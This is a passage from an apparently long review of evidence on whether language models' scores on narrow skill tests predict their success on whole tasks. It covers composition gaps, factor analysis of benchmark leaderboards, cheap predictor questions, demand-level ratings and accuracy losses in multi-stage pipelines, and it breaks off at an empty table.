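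Even with all the answers, MilestoneRL-2K solved fewer than half of the 354 problems. In the study, a problem falls in the composition gap if the model solves every step alone but never solves the problem under any of the three conditions. The composition gap was the largest category of failure for every model, at 33% to 48% of problems. The next table uses the study's counts to recompute the gap under two other definitions.

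| Model | Passed every step alone | Of these, failed without help | Of these, failed even with all the help | Failed with all the help, as a share of all 354 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 306 | 77% | 56% | 48% |
| OutcomeRL-2K | 296 | 70% | 52% | 44% |
| MilestoneRL-2K | 314 | 72% | 53% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 306 | 54% | 39% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 268 | 86% | 64% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 264 | 59% | 47% | 35% |

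The third column is closest to the original definition. Its figures are far higher than those the study reports, but they overstate how much difficulty models have in combining steps. A model passes a step if it gets it right at least once in eight attempts, so a model that succeeds at a step one time in five passes it with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If a problem has three such steps, the model gets all three right in 0.8% of attempts and has about a 6% chance of doing so at least once in eight. The problem could therefore count toward the third column even if the model had no special difficulty combining steps. The stricter definition is more informative because supplying the answers to the steps rules out this explanation.

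The percentages also depend on how the researchers chose the problems. They looked for problems on which a model solves the parts but fails the whole, so the set was bound to show a large gap. A similar screen with a related model selected 7% of the problems in MATH500, a standard benchmark, and 63% of those from AIME. The counts are better evidence of which models have larger gaps than of how common the gap is in mathematics. The ranking of models stayed broadly the same whichever of the six models the researchers used to screen the problems.

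### What is left after checking the failures

GPT-5.5 reviewed each model's composition failures and flagged 22% to 29% of them as grading or format errors, such as a correct answer that the grading code couldn't parse or a wrong reference answer. Without these, the gap covers 24% to 37% of problems.

The researchers had read 100 problems that MilestoneRL-2K never solved and labelled 18 as genuine failures to combine steps. To look for direct evidence, they gave these 18 to Qwen3-8B, a different model of the same size, along with the roadmap and every intermediate answer, and graded eight attempts at each by hand. Qwen3-8B solved 16 of the 18 at least once. Five of the problems had defective reference answers, and one had a wrong intermediate answer.

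One problem remained a clear example. Qwen3-8B solved each step separately in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem all eight times even when given both answers. The problem was solvable, since gpt-oss-20b got it right in six of eight attempts with the same help. This one example shows that the failure exists but can't support a rate of 24% to 37%, and Qwen3-8B's success on 16 of the hand-picked cases suggests that the true rate is lower. The re-run isn't conclusive either, because a different model originally failed these problems.

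The researchers did not test models on the last step of each roadmap, which joins the intermediate results, because its answer is the answer to the problem. So a model that "solves every step alone" has solved every step except the last. If the last step is itself difficult, a model may fail the whole problem because it lacks that skill, and this looks the same as failing to combine skills. Some roadmaps also left out a step needed to get from one result to the next. Supporters of whole-task tests could reply that joining results is the ability in dispute, but then the study measured how hard joining is on these problems, not whether otherwise capable models tend to lack that ability.

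The labels also depend on the roadmap. When a second strong model wrote new roadmaps, the labels matched the originals on only 22 of 39 problems, because the new roadmaps had more steps and a model had to pass them all. Whether a model could solve a problem with help was much more stable. In a pilot with ten programming problems, 88.8% of attempts passed once the model had a roadmap and working helper functions, so any composition gap there could only be small.

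### Facts that a model knows but can't chain

A test of facts leaves little doubt about which steps a problem contains, because comparing two dates takes little more than knowing them. Yu and colleagues wrote 390 questions about the order of historical events, each requiring 2 to 11 facts. They count a failure only if the model answers each sub-question correctly and consistently gives the right date when they reword the question. These checks exclude many cases that would have counted if a single correct answer were enough. They lower the measured gap by 2.5 to 9.8 points, so unstable knowledge explains a small part of it.

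Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters recalled single facts about equally well, with 88% to 90% of answers stable. They differed much more on questions that only asked which of two events came first, where the events were more than 50 years apart. Qwen3-8B got none of 17 wrong, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 12% of 25 wrong, and DeepHermes-3 got 47% of 19 wrong. DeepHermes-3 was thus about as accurate as guessing when it compared two dates it could recall. With 19 questions, the margin of error is wide, roughly 27% to 68%, but even the lower end is far above Qwen3-8B's error rate.

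All of the models failed more often on longer chains. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 70% of questions that needed four facts and 81% of those that needed eight. The operation a question required mattered as much as the length of the chain. With four facts, Qwen3-8B failed 38.5% of questions about which events came after a given one and 92.9% of those that required putting all the events in order. About 28% of the failures that Yu and colleagues examined across the models were scoring or format errors.

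The standard prompt limited Qwen3-8B to a few sentences of reasoning. When Yu and colleagues let it reason at length before answering, most of this gap closed. The model corrected 23 of 32 failures, and its failure rate stayed between 19% and 29% for chains of four, six and eight facts. It was able to combine the facts but needed more than a short answer to do so.

Training closed part of the gap too. Yu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for correct final answers on chains of two and four facts. Its failure rate on four-fact chains fell from 69.8% to 24.5%, while its knowledge of single facts barely changed. On chains of eight facts, which the training had left out, the rate fell only from 81.1% to 74.2%. More intensive training that included eight-fact chains lowered it to 36.0%. Training the same model to imitate written reasoning made it worse. This fits the results of Zhao and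 colleagues on Skill-Mix, where training on single skills did little to improve performance on combinations of three.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tests a wider range of two-step tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. It uses the original measure: among items where the model gets both steps right, the share where it fails the whole task. The models saw ten examples before answering. The table shows some results for four of the tasks combined.

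| Model | Composition gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, which reasons before answering | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering | 31% |

Larger models do better, but with diminishing returns. The gap didn't shrink at all between the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Reasoning helped OpenAI's model more than DeepSeek's, though GPT-4o and o4-mini may also differ in other ways. Reasoning lets a model write down the author's name before looking for a birth year, instead of having to work out the author internally on the way to the year.

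A model sometimes answers a two-step question without working out the intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the internal states of a small Llama model while it answered such questions correctly. When it had to find a word's opposite and translate it, the opposite appeared partway through the computation. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, and the model seemed to go straight from film to year. If so, a test of whether it knows the director measures knowledge it doesn't use in the whole task, and passing both parts would be no reason to expect it to pass the whole.

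Models can also solve a whole problem after failing one of its steps. In the OracleLadder study, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 35 problems without help although it had failed at least one of their steps in isolation. This may happen because the model takes a different route from the teacher's, or because the isolated step lacks context, as some in *STaD* probably did. A composition gap leaves these cases out because it counts only the items on which a model does better on the parts than on the whole.

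### Conditions that make a question easier

Combined questions can also be easier than their parts. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) tested open models with up to 8 billion parameters on the positions of wards, the small electoral districts of British cities. A single question asks whether one ward is west of another, and a combined question asks whether it is both west of the other ward and next to it. The models did better on the combined questions when the answer was yes or no, but the advantage was inconsistent on multiple-choice questions.

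These questions are conjunctions, in which several conditions apply to the same thing and the model can check them in any order. The birth-year question is a chain, in which the second step needs the result of the first, so if a model gets the author wrong, its knowledge of birth dates won't help. In a conjunction, a model that misjudges whether two wards share a border can still judge the direction correctly, and that may be enough to answer the question.

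A multiple-choice question might ask which of three wards is both close to a given ward and north of it. One wrong option is north but far away, and the other is close but south. A model that knows directions but nothing about distances can rule out the southern ward and guess between the other two, so it is right half the time. On a question about distance alone, it would not have that extra clue and would be right a third of the time. Yes-or-no questions work similarly when the answer is no, because one false condition settles it.

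The study is weak evidence that models are good at combining skills. With standard prompts, the models got 48% to 56% of the yes-or-no questions right, where guessing gets 50%. The way the wrong options were written may also have made the single questions look harder. In part of the study, a combined question and its single questions share the same three options. If a wrong option fails only the distance condition, it is a correct answer to the question about direction, but a model that chose it would be marked wrong. By Radouane and colleagues' measure of the gap, even the best model on the yes-or-no questions got 13% of the combined questions wrong after getting all their single questions right.

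Conjunctions are harder when a model has to produce something that meets all the conditions than when it chooses among given options. Each added condition helps a model eliminate options, but it gives a model that is writing another way to fail. The writing tasks of Harada and colleagues and the Skill-Mix texts are both conjunctions, and success on both fell as the number of requirements grew.

The expense report contains both a chain and a conjunction. Reading the receipts, adding them up and putting the total in the note form a chain, so a misread fare makes both the total and the note wrong. The requirements that the note be short, give the total and mention the dinner form a conjunction, and the model can miss one and meet the others. A composition gap averaged over the two would not describe either accurately, and a gap measured on multiple-choice questions would be weak evidence about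 both.

### Evidence from the newest models

The studies above used mostly open models, many of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The results on reasoning suggest that newer models, which reason at length before they answer, should have smaller gaps on short chains, but there is less evidence on long chains. The drop that Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues found for Claude Opus 5 isn't evidence about long chains, because the questions in their prompts were independent and the model never had to use one answer to work out the next.

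*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Mind2Act World, a benchmark of 30 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, and tested GPT-6 Astra on it. Ten tasks test memory and decisions with easy movements, such as matching cards. Ten test precise or timely movement with clear instructions, such as picking items off a conveyor. The last ten require both, such as assembling meals on a conveyor from remembered orders. GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot by choosing motion tools based on camera images, succeeded in 52.7% of attempts at the memory tasks, 39.0% at the movement tasks and 12.0% at the combined tasks.

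Huang and colleagues suggest comparing the combined rate with the product of the two single-skill rates, which is 20.6%. The combined rate is well below that, but the comparison changes when the results are split by difficulty.

| Difficulty | Memory | Movement | Product | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64% | 44% | 28% | 26% |
| Medium | 50% | 39% | 20% | 7% |
| Hard | 44% | 34% | 15% | 3% |

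At the easy level, GPT-6 Astra does about as well as the product of its memory and movement success rates predicts, so there is no sign of a composition gap. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, though, so a gap of a few points could go undetected. The shortfall appears at the harder levels, where the combined tasks add more operations that depend on earlier ones. Multiplying the two rates assumes that a task needs one success of each kind. If a medium task needed one success at remembering and two at moving, the predicted success rate would be 7.6%, close to what GPT-6 Astra achieved. The combined tasks were also longer, with demonstrations averaging 100 seconds, against 59 for memory tasks and 24 for movement tasks.

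The analysis of failures supports the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues used rules, a language model and human reviewers to find the first unrecoverable error in every failed attempt by three of their nine systems. For GPT-6 Astra, 55.3% of these errors were in carrying out a movement, such as losing a grip. Errors in using the outcome of one action to choose the next made up 6% to 11% of each system's total. Most attempts at the combined tasks ended before the robot reached the point of combining skills. Huang and colleagues still call composition the main open problem, but their success rates support this more strongly than their diagnoses of the failures do.

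Some of the weaknesses have no counterpart in office work such as preparing an expense claim. GPT-6 Astra never completed a task that required continuous control while touching an object, such as carrying a tray with a ball on it, and it often gave up after the motion planner rejected the positions it requested. The memory tasks are closer to language work. GPT-6 Astra matched cards in 93% of attempts but never kept track of a workpiece hidden under covers that were changing places. Long documents and spreadsheets can also require keeping track of something that changes, but a model that fails to do so from camera images might still succeed with text.

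The robot results also don't measure the composition gap in the original sense, because the single and combined tasks are different and no one knows which combined tasks had all their parts right. Huang and colleagues plan to address this by giving the system the information it would otherwise have to remember, and separately by letting it call scripted movements that always work. Any failures that remained with both kinds of help would be failures to combine skills. Researchers could run the same experiment on an expense claim by giving the model correct receipt data and a working spreadsheet formula. This would cost far less than the robot attempts, which averaged $25 each for GPT-6 Astra.

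## Whether scores on narrow tests predict scores on whole tasks

Narrow tests may rank models correctly even if every model fails many whole tasks whose parts it passes. A correct ranking is enough for choosing a model, but an employer deciding whether anyone needs to check the expense claims a model processes also has to know how often the model gets them right.

### Order and level

Suppose three models take the narrow tests for the expense report and then attempt complete reports.

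| Model | Average score on the parts | Complete reports correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% |
| B | 75% | 20% |
| C | 90% | 40% |

The narrow tests rank the models in the right order, so a buyer who used them to choose C would choose well. But they overstate how well C does on the whole task, because its 90% score on them is more than twice the share of reports it gets right.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together across models. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. In the table it is 0.997. Rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is exactly 1. Both figures would stay the same if every model's whole-task score were halved.

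A composition gap measures how a model's scores on whole tasks differ from its scores on the parts, while a correlation shows whether models that do better on the parts also do better on whole tasks. If all models lose accuracy in a similar way when they combine skills, the gaps can be large and the correlation still high. The correlation falls when models with similar narrow scores differ in how well they combine skills. The three small models that Yu and colleagues tested on historical dates knew single facts about equally well but differed widely in comparing two dates, so a test of single facts could not have ranked them on the comparison.

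A model's score on the whole task can still be predictable if somebody has already run it on a few other models. In the table, multiplying a model's score on the parts by 1.17 and subtracting 66 gives 4%, 22% and 39%, all within two points of the actual whole-task scores. The same formula predicts 28% for a new model that scores 80% on the parts. For a model that scores 50% it predicts −7.5%, which is impossible, so the formula is reliable only for models similar to those used to fit it.

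### Hidden abilities behind the scores

A leaderboard with twelve benchmarks has 66 correlations, one for each pair of benchmarks. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden abilities, called factors, that would produce all of them. In its basic form, it treats a language model's score on a test as the sum of the model's abilities, each multiplied by a number called a loading, plus an error specific to that test, such as one caused by a confusing instruction. A high loading means that the ability strongly affects the score.

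If two arithmetic tests and two reading tests each have a loading of 0.9 on the ability they measure, the correlation between two tests of the same ability is the product of their loadings, 0.81. The correlation between an arithmetic test and a reading test is 0.81 multiplied by the correlation between the two abilities.

| Pair of tests | One general ability | Two unrelated abilities | Two abilities that correlate at 0.8 |
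|---|---|---|---|
| Two arithmetic tests | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Two reading tests | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| One of each | 0.81 | 0 | 0.65 |

An analyst has to infer the abilities from the correlations alone. If the bottom row matches the others, the data give no reason to separate arithmetic from reading. The third column is harder to interpret, because the only evidence for a second ability is the difference between 0.81 and 0.65. The number of factors an analyst keeps therefore depends on the rule for deciding when such a difference is big enough to count as a second ability. Some earlier studies of language models settled on three factors and others on eight.

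### Twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether benchmarks of economic work measure anything that other benchmarks miss. The data came from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model under the same conditions. On 6 July 2026 its leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. Zhu kept the 421 with enough scores to analyse, and the main results come from the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

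Zhu counts four of the twelve as economic: GDPval, the command-line jobs of Terminal-Bench v2.1, and two tests related to the customer-service benchmark tau-bench. The other eight include exam questions, physics problems, scientific coding and instruction-following tests. They also include a harder set of command-line jobs, so this division only roughly matches the one between whole-task and narrow tests.

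Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the scores with random numbers. After rescaling, each of the twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variation. The strongest pattern in the scores accounted for 9.53 units and the next for 0.91. In random tables of the same shape, the second pattern reaches about 1.57 units, so the test supported keeping only one factor. The result was the same after Zhu removed the effect of release dates, so by this test the economic benchmarks have no factor of their own.

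However, the rule made it hard for a second factor to pass. The first factor accounted for 9.53 units, leaving only 2.47 for the other eleven, and a second factor would have needed nearly two-thirds of that remainder. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. The harder command-line jobs and a test of general knowledge that penalises wrong answers did too, so "economic" is a doubtful name for that factor.

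Zhu then tested prediction directly by hiding one economic benchmark and predicting its scores from the other eleven, for models not used to fit the prediction rule. One version of the rule used only the average of the eleven scores, and the other used three factors that summarise them. Scores were scaled so that guessing the average for every model gives a mean squared error of about 1.

| Information used | Share of variation predicted | Approximate mean squared error |
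|---|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 46% | 0.54 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% | 0.23 |
| Three factors from the other eleven | 81% | 0.19 |

Using three factors instead of the average reduced the error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the error that remained. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, by 0.048 on average. The gain therefore shows that the twelve benchmarks contain more information than a single average does, but not that economic work needs a special ability.

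These results come from ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum and discourages extreme weights. With two tree-based methods, which sort models into groups using a series of cut-offs, three factors did worse than one, increasing the error by 0.23 with one method and 0.18 with the other. Both increases are several times the gain under ridge regression. Zhu gives more weight to the ridge result because the tree methods predicted worse even from the average alone. That is reasonable, since such methods usually need far more than 96 examples. But the analysis plan did not name a method in advance, so the claim that several factors beat one is weaker than it appears from the interval. The simple average predicted well under every method.

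When Zhu hid GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks stayed among the predictors, so part of the 77% may come from one whole-task benchmark predicting another. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would be a stricter test. The leaderboard reports GDPval as an Elo rating, which is based on how often judges prefer a model's work to that of other models. Even a perfect forecast of that rating would show how a model compares with its competitors, not what share of its reports a client could use.

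### Skills that grow together

High correlations between scores don't prove that a single ability produces them all, because models improve in many ways at once.

| Model | Year of release | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 2024 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Across the four models, reading and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.88. Within each year, though, the model with the higher reading score has the lower arithmetic score. The correlation comes entirely from progress between 2024 and 2026, when developers might have improved both skills by adding data and computing power. Factor analysis of these scores would find one strong factor, which researchers could easily label general ability.

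On Zhu's leaderboard, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis with three factors, the first factor's share of the explained variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Removing the trend also removes some real progress, since later models are better partly because their developers found better methods.

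Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 open models and 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The mean rank correlation between the sets was 0.64. It was 0.93 for two sets that both involve looking up attributes in a list, but only 0.11 between questions about sport and puzzles about who is lying. Kearns then fitted a curve relating size to score for each set and correlated what the curves left unexplained, which lowered the mean to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between the tests, but much of it remains after the adjustment.

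Kearns also reports that one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation in a standard factor analysis of the raw scores, while the largest factor accounted for 41% in a model that included size. But that model also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the limits at 0% and 100%, and the rescaling alone lowered the largest factor's share to 41%. Zhu originally attributed the drop to size and used it to set a threshold for the date adjustment, a mistake that Zhu's paper corrects.

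Kearns's data supported five factors, while Zhu's supported one. Chance patterns are weaker in Kearns's sample of 4,395 models than in Zhu's sample of 96, so Kearns could detect smaller factors. Zhu's finding of a single ability may be due as much to the number of models tested as to the models themselves.

Shared growth matters less for forecasting than for theory, because if reading and arithmetic always improve together, a reading score predicts arithmetic whatever the reason. But it matters to a buyer, who usually compares models released within a few months of each other. Narrow scores could reliably separate this year's models from those of two years ago and still be useless for choosing among this year's, as in the invented example. Still, release date and size alone predicted 46% of the variation in Zhu's economic benchmarks, while the average of the other scores predicted 77%, so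 the scores contain information that release date and size don't.

### Cheap questions in place of agent tasks

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tested prediction on models much closer together in time, all from 2025 and 2026. They tried to forecast scores on four agent benchmarks from short questions that need a single model call. The benchmarks were GAIA (research questions that may need web browsing), SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multimodal (software repairs), and SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a reported bug).

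Song and colleagues had scores for 14 models on all four agent benchmarks and on about 44,000 questions from 19 other benchmarks. For each agent benchmark, their method picks 100 questions. It looks for questions that models good at the agent benchmark tend to get right and other models tend to get wrong, or the reverse. For part of the set, it also favours questions that reflect the broad differences between models. It then fits a formula that predicts a model's score on the agent benchmark from its answers. To check the predictions, they left out one model at a time, chose the questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score.

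| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models put in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

Running the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs about $595 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the 100 questions cost less than 1% of a full agent evaluation. Even 25 questions gave an average error of 4.0 points and ordered 84% of pairs correctly, compared with 3.4 points and 89% for 500 questions.

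The smallest error in the table is two points, on SWE-bench Verified, but the models' scores on that benchmark must be close together, because a standard alternative method had an average error of only 2.8 points with a rank correlation of just 0.15. An error of two points can therefore be too large to separate neighbouring models, and one pair in five came out in the wrong order. Across all four benchmarks, Song and colleagues consider the order of the models a stronger signal than their exact scores.

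Narrow questions can predict scores on whole tasks without showing which skills those tasks require. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are text-only, yet of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on it, 63 came from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web pages, and only 7 tested writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle the coding questions, so those questions didn't distinguish between the models. A developer who trained a model on visual puzzles because of this list might find that it was no better at repairing software.

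Song and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the questions could optimise for them and get a high predicted score without improving the agent. They suggest keeping the questions secret or changing them regularly. They also expect larger prediction errors for models unlike the 14 in the study, and all their agent results come from one harness. A new harness that lets agents recover from mistakes could raise scores on the agent benchmarks without changing answers to the short questions.

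This kind of forecast reduces the need for whole-task tests but can't replace them. Someone first has to run the agent benchmark on a dozen models to find out which questions predict its scores, and has to do so again as models change.

### Short work questions and finished deliverables

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (*Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, 2026) chose questions by occupation instead of by statistical fit. They built benchmarks of 50 short requests each for 43 of the 44 occupations in GDPval. A language model played a worker in the occupation and wrote requests that a chatbot could help with, and a second model checked that the requests were realistic and answerable. A third model graded each answer against one from o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. The requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, while Wan and colleagues estimate that the GDPval tasks cost more than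 $500,000.

These requests are closer to single skills than to finished jobs. Wan and colleagues give the example of legal research, where the GDPval task would be to write the legal brief itself. They concede that GDPval is better for testing agents and tool use.

Within each occupation, the rank correlation between ten models' order on the short requests and their order on the GDPval tasks averaged 0.67. With ten models, this means that a model's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about two places. That is good enough to drop the weakest candidates but not to pick the best one.

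Part of the disagreement must come from chance. GDPval has only 30 tasks per occupation, so a model's score for one occupation can easily be off by more than ten points. This noise lowers the correlation even if the short requests are good predictors, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.67.

It is less clear that the occupations matter. Wan and colleagues found that their occupation scores predicted GDPval at least as well as general capability benchmarks in most comparisons, though not every result was statistically significant. But their benchmarks of particular work activities, such as developing teaching materials, ranked the models in nearly the same order. Of the 37 activities with a clear winner, the same model ranked first in 35. If the order is nearly the same everywhere, most of the agreement with GDPval must come from the models' general strength, as on Zhu's leaderboard.

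Some activities also separated models much better than others. Requests for advice and instruction produced the widest spread of scores, and requests about maintaining records produced some of the narrowest. An expense claim is mostly record-keeping, so short record-keeping requests might not distinguish the candidates at all, even if complete claims would.

### Rating what each question demands

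All of these methods predict a model's average score on a benchmark, which doesn't help forecast its performance on a particular task. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a set of AIME problems, for example, but that average alone gives the same forecast for the easiest problem and the hardest. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduces ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method for predicting results on individual items.

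ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover features that make an item harder without requiring more skill. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with a written description and examples for each level. A language model reads an item and assigns it a level on every scale. For example, a puzzle about a girl who doesn't know that somebody has moved her marble might get 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in this way and tested 15 models on them.

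A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. In the paper's simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The forecast is that the model will fail, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the item demands 4. Comparing the scales also identifies which ability is too low, which the cheap questions in *PACE* cannot do.

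The abilities found by factor analysis depend on which models and benchmarks the analyst includes. Microsoft's *ADeLe* fixes its scales before any model takes the test, so one model's ability score doesn't change when another joins the leaderboard. ADeLe's scores can also be compared across benchmarks of different difficulty. The paper notes that the same model can score above 90% on one benchmark labelled "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more. A low score on a whole task may likewise reflect harder steps rather than difficulty in combining them.

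To forecast success, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each model, using the demand levels and how hard it is to guess the answer. Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The predictors did better than alternatives that worked from the text of the items, especially on tasks and benchmarks missing from their training data. How good 88% is depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model solves 80% of the items, always predicting success will be right 80% of the time.

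One of the 18 scales, Volume, is directly relevant to whole tasks. An item that combines ten simple additions and requires all ten to be right is harder than a single addition but demands no more quantitative reasoning. The researchers call combining questions this way amalgamation and say it makes benchmarks underestimate what models can do. The Volume scale records it separately, so the predictor can forecast more failures on long items without lowering the model's arithmetic rating. For an employer who needs all ten additions to be right, though, the lower score is not an underestimate.

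Composition gaps are a harder problem. Studies of them found cases where a model had enough of every ability a task needed and still failed, which the simplified example assumes can't happen. A trained predictor can partly correct for this by learning from past results that certain demands are harder together than apart. But the ratings describe how much of each ability an item needs, and two jobs with the same ratings can differ in whether a mistake in one step spoils the next. The 63 tasks come from ordinary benchmarks, and the researchers treat interactive evaluation as a later step. Testing whether the 88% holds for complete jobs, such as expense claims, would require rating the jobs, forecasting the result of each one, and then running the models.

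## One model call or a pipeline of stages

If a model does well on separate skills but fails the whole task, an obvious remedy is to split the task and give each part to a separate call or tool. The expense report then becomes a transcription, a sum and a short note, which are much like the narrow tests. But later stages work from the output of earlier ones, which may contain errors, while a narrow test supplies clean input, so a pipeline can fail even if every stage passes its own test.

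### What a pipeline costs and what it makes visible

Splitting a task among several model calls usually costs more and takes longer. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested three-stage pipelines on multiple-choice questions from school exams, logic tests and programming. A planner call proposed an answer, an executor call reworked it and a critic call reviewed it. The pipelines cost about two to three times as much as simple single calls. The median wait rose from about 2 seconds in the lightest set-ups to between 20 and 25 seconds in the heaviest.

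The strongest model gained little accuracy from the extra calls. Three calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.5% on the exam questions, 85.2% on logic and 99.2% on programming, while one call scored 92.4%, 84.5% and 99.2%. Weaker models seemed to gain far more. Claude Sonnet 4 got 53.5% of the programming questions right in a single call and 97.6% with three calls in a row. Most of that apparent gain probably comes from differences in how Barrak prompted the single call and the planner, because Claude was already right about 96% of the time as the planner, before any other call had contributed.

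A pipeline leaves a record of what each stage produced. Barrak used that record to trace every wrong final answer to a stage. He attributed the error to the critic if it had changed a correct answer, to the executor if it had changed the planner's correct answer, and to the planner otherwise. As planners, GPT-4o was wrong on 40.5% of the exam questions and Gemini on 7.4%. The record also shows which models are good at correcting others. As an executor, Claude corrected the planner's wrong answer in 10.0% of cases and made a correct answer wrong in 0.25%, while the figures for GPT-4o were 2.3% and 1.3%.

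This tracing was easy because all three stages answered the same question, so one answer key worked for all of them. The expense pipeline would need separate keys for the list of amounts, the form and the note.

A developer can also replace one part of a pipeline and keep the rest. *ThreatForest* (2026) compares a ten-stage pipeline that maps the ways attackers could target a piece of software with a single call to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The single call produced a smaller, shallower map that varied more, but the pipeline was worse at matching attacks to known techniques. It did this matching with a small text-matching model that looked for the most similar known technique, and Claude did better when asked to name the technique directly. A developer could replace that component without changing the other stages, whereas changing a single call's prompt can affect its whole output.

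### Measuring the loss at an interface

A pipeline with no faulty component can still lose accuracy in the handoffs between stages. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in 21 open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. It used 200 problems from GSM-Hard, a harder version of the GSM8K school math problems, and 200 from MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

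Their main pipeline has four stages, each a separate call to the same model. The first lists the quantities in the problem and what the problem asks for, the next writes the expressions to compute, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. In the strict condition, every stage after the first receives only the previous stage's output. In the full condition, every stage also receives the original problem. The model, the instructions for each stage and the limit on output length stay the same. The decomposition tax is the difference in accuracy:

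tax = accuracy(full) − accuracy(strict)

The largest tax in their main set of comparisons was for Gemma 3 12B, a model from Google, on MATH-500.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One call | 79.5% |
| Pipeline, full condition | 55.5% |
| Pipeline, strict condition | 15.0% |

Giving every stage the original problem raises the pipeline's score from 15.0 to 55.5, so the tax is 40.5 points. That is about 63% of the 64.5-point gap between the strict pipeline and a single call, which leaves a gap of 24 points. The median recovery was also 63% across all the comparisons in which a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than five points.

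Gemma 3 12B is an extreme case, but the loss is common. Of the 20 models that ran the four-stage pipeline, 17 had a tax with a 95% interval entirely above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. Stronger models also lost accuracy. Gemma 4 12B solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in one call and 45.0% in the strict pipeline, and its tax was 37 points.

Adding the problem to every prompt also makes the prompts longer, and length alone might change the results. To check this, Bu and colleagues ran a placebo that kept the problem's layout and word count but replaced all of its words, or all but one, with blanks. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did. On GSM-Hard, the three models that received it scored half a point to one point lower than in the strict condition, so the gain came from the content. They did not run a placebo on MATH-500, the source of the headline case.

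Supplying half of the problem also recovered almost none of the loss, and supplying three quarters recovered 15% to 40% of it. This makes sense for mathematics, where a problem with one condition missing often has no definite answer.

The strict condition is harsher than many real pipelines because it removes the original problem and the outputs of all but the latest stage. The tax therefore includes the effect of losing that history. The full condition isn't a pure test of the pipeline either, since a stage that has the whole problem can ignore the message it received and start again. Bu and colleagues also didn't give the strict pipeline extra tokens for something else, such as a second attempt. Their only clean comparison outside mathematics is a word task called LastLetter, where the tax was smaller in all four pairings of model and pipeline.

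### What the message should keep

The loss from splitting a task into stages depends heavily on what each stage passes on. In the problem about Janet's ducks, a list reading "16, 3, 4, $2; find daily earnings" contains every number but omits that Janet eats three eggs and bakes with four, so the next stage has to guess what to do with those numbers.

Bu and colleagues tested this by changing one stage's instruction in a three-stage pipeline. They varied whether the stage had to keep the relationships between the quantities and whether it had to write prose or a list. The table gives the tax for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, in percentage points.

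| What the stage must pass on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
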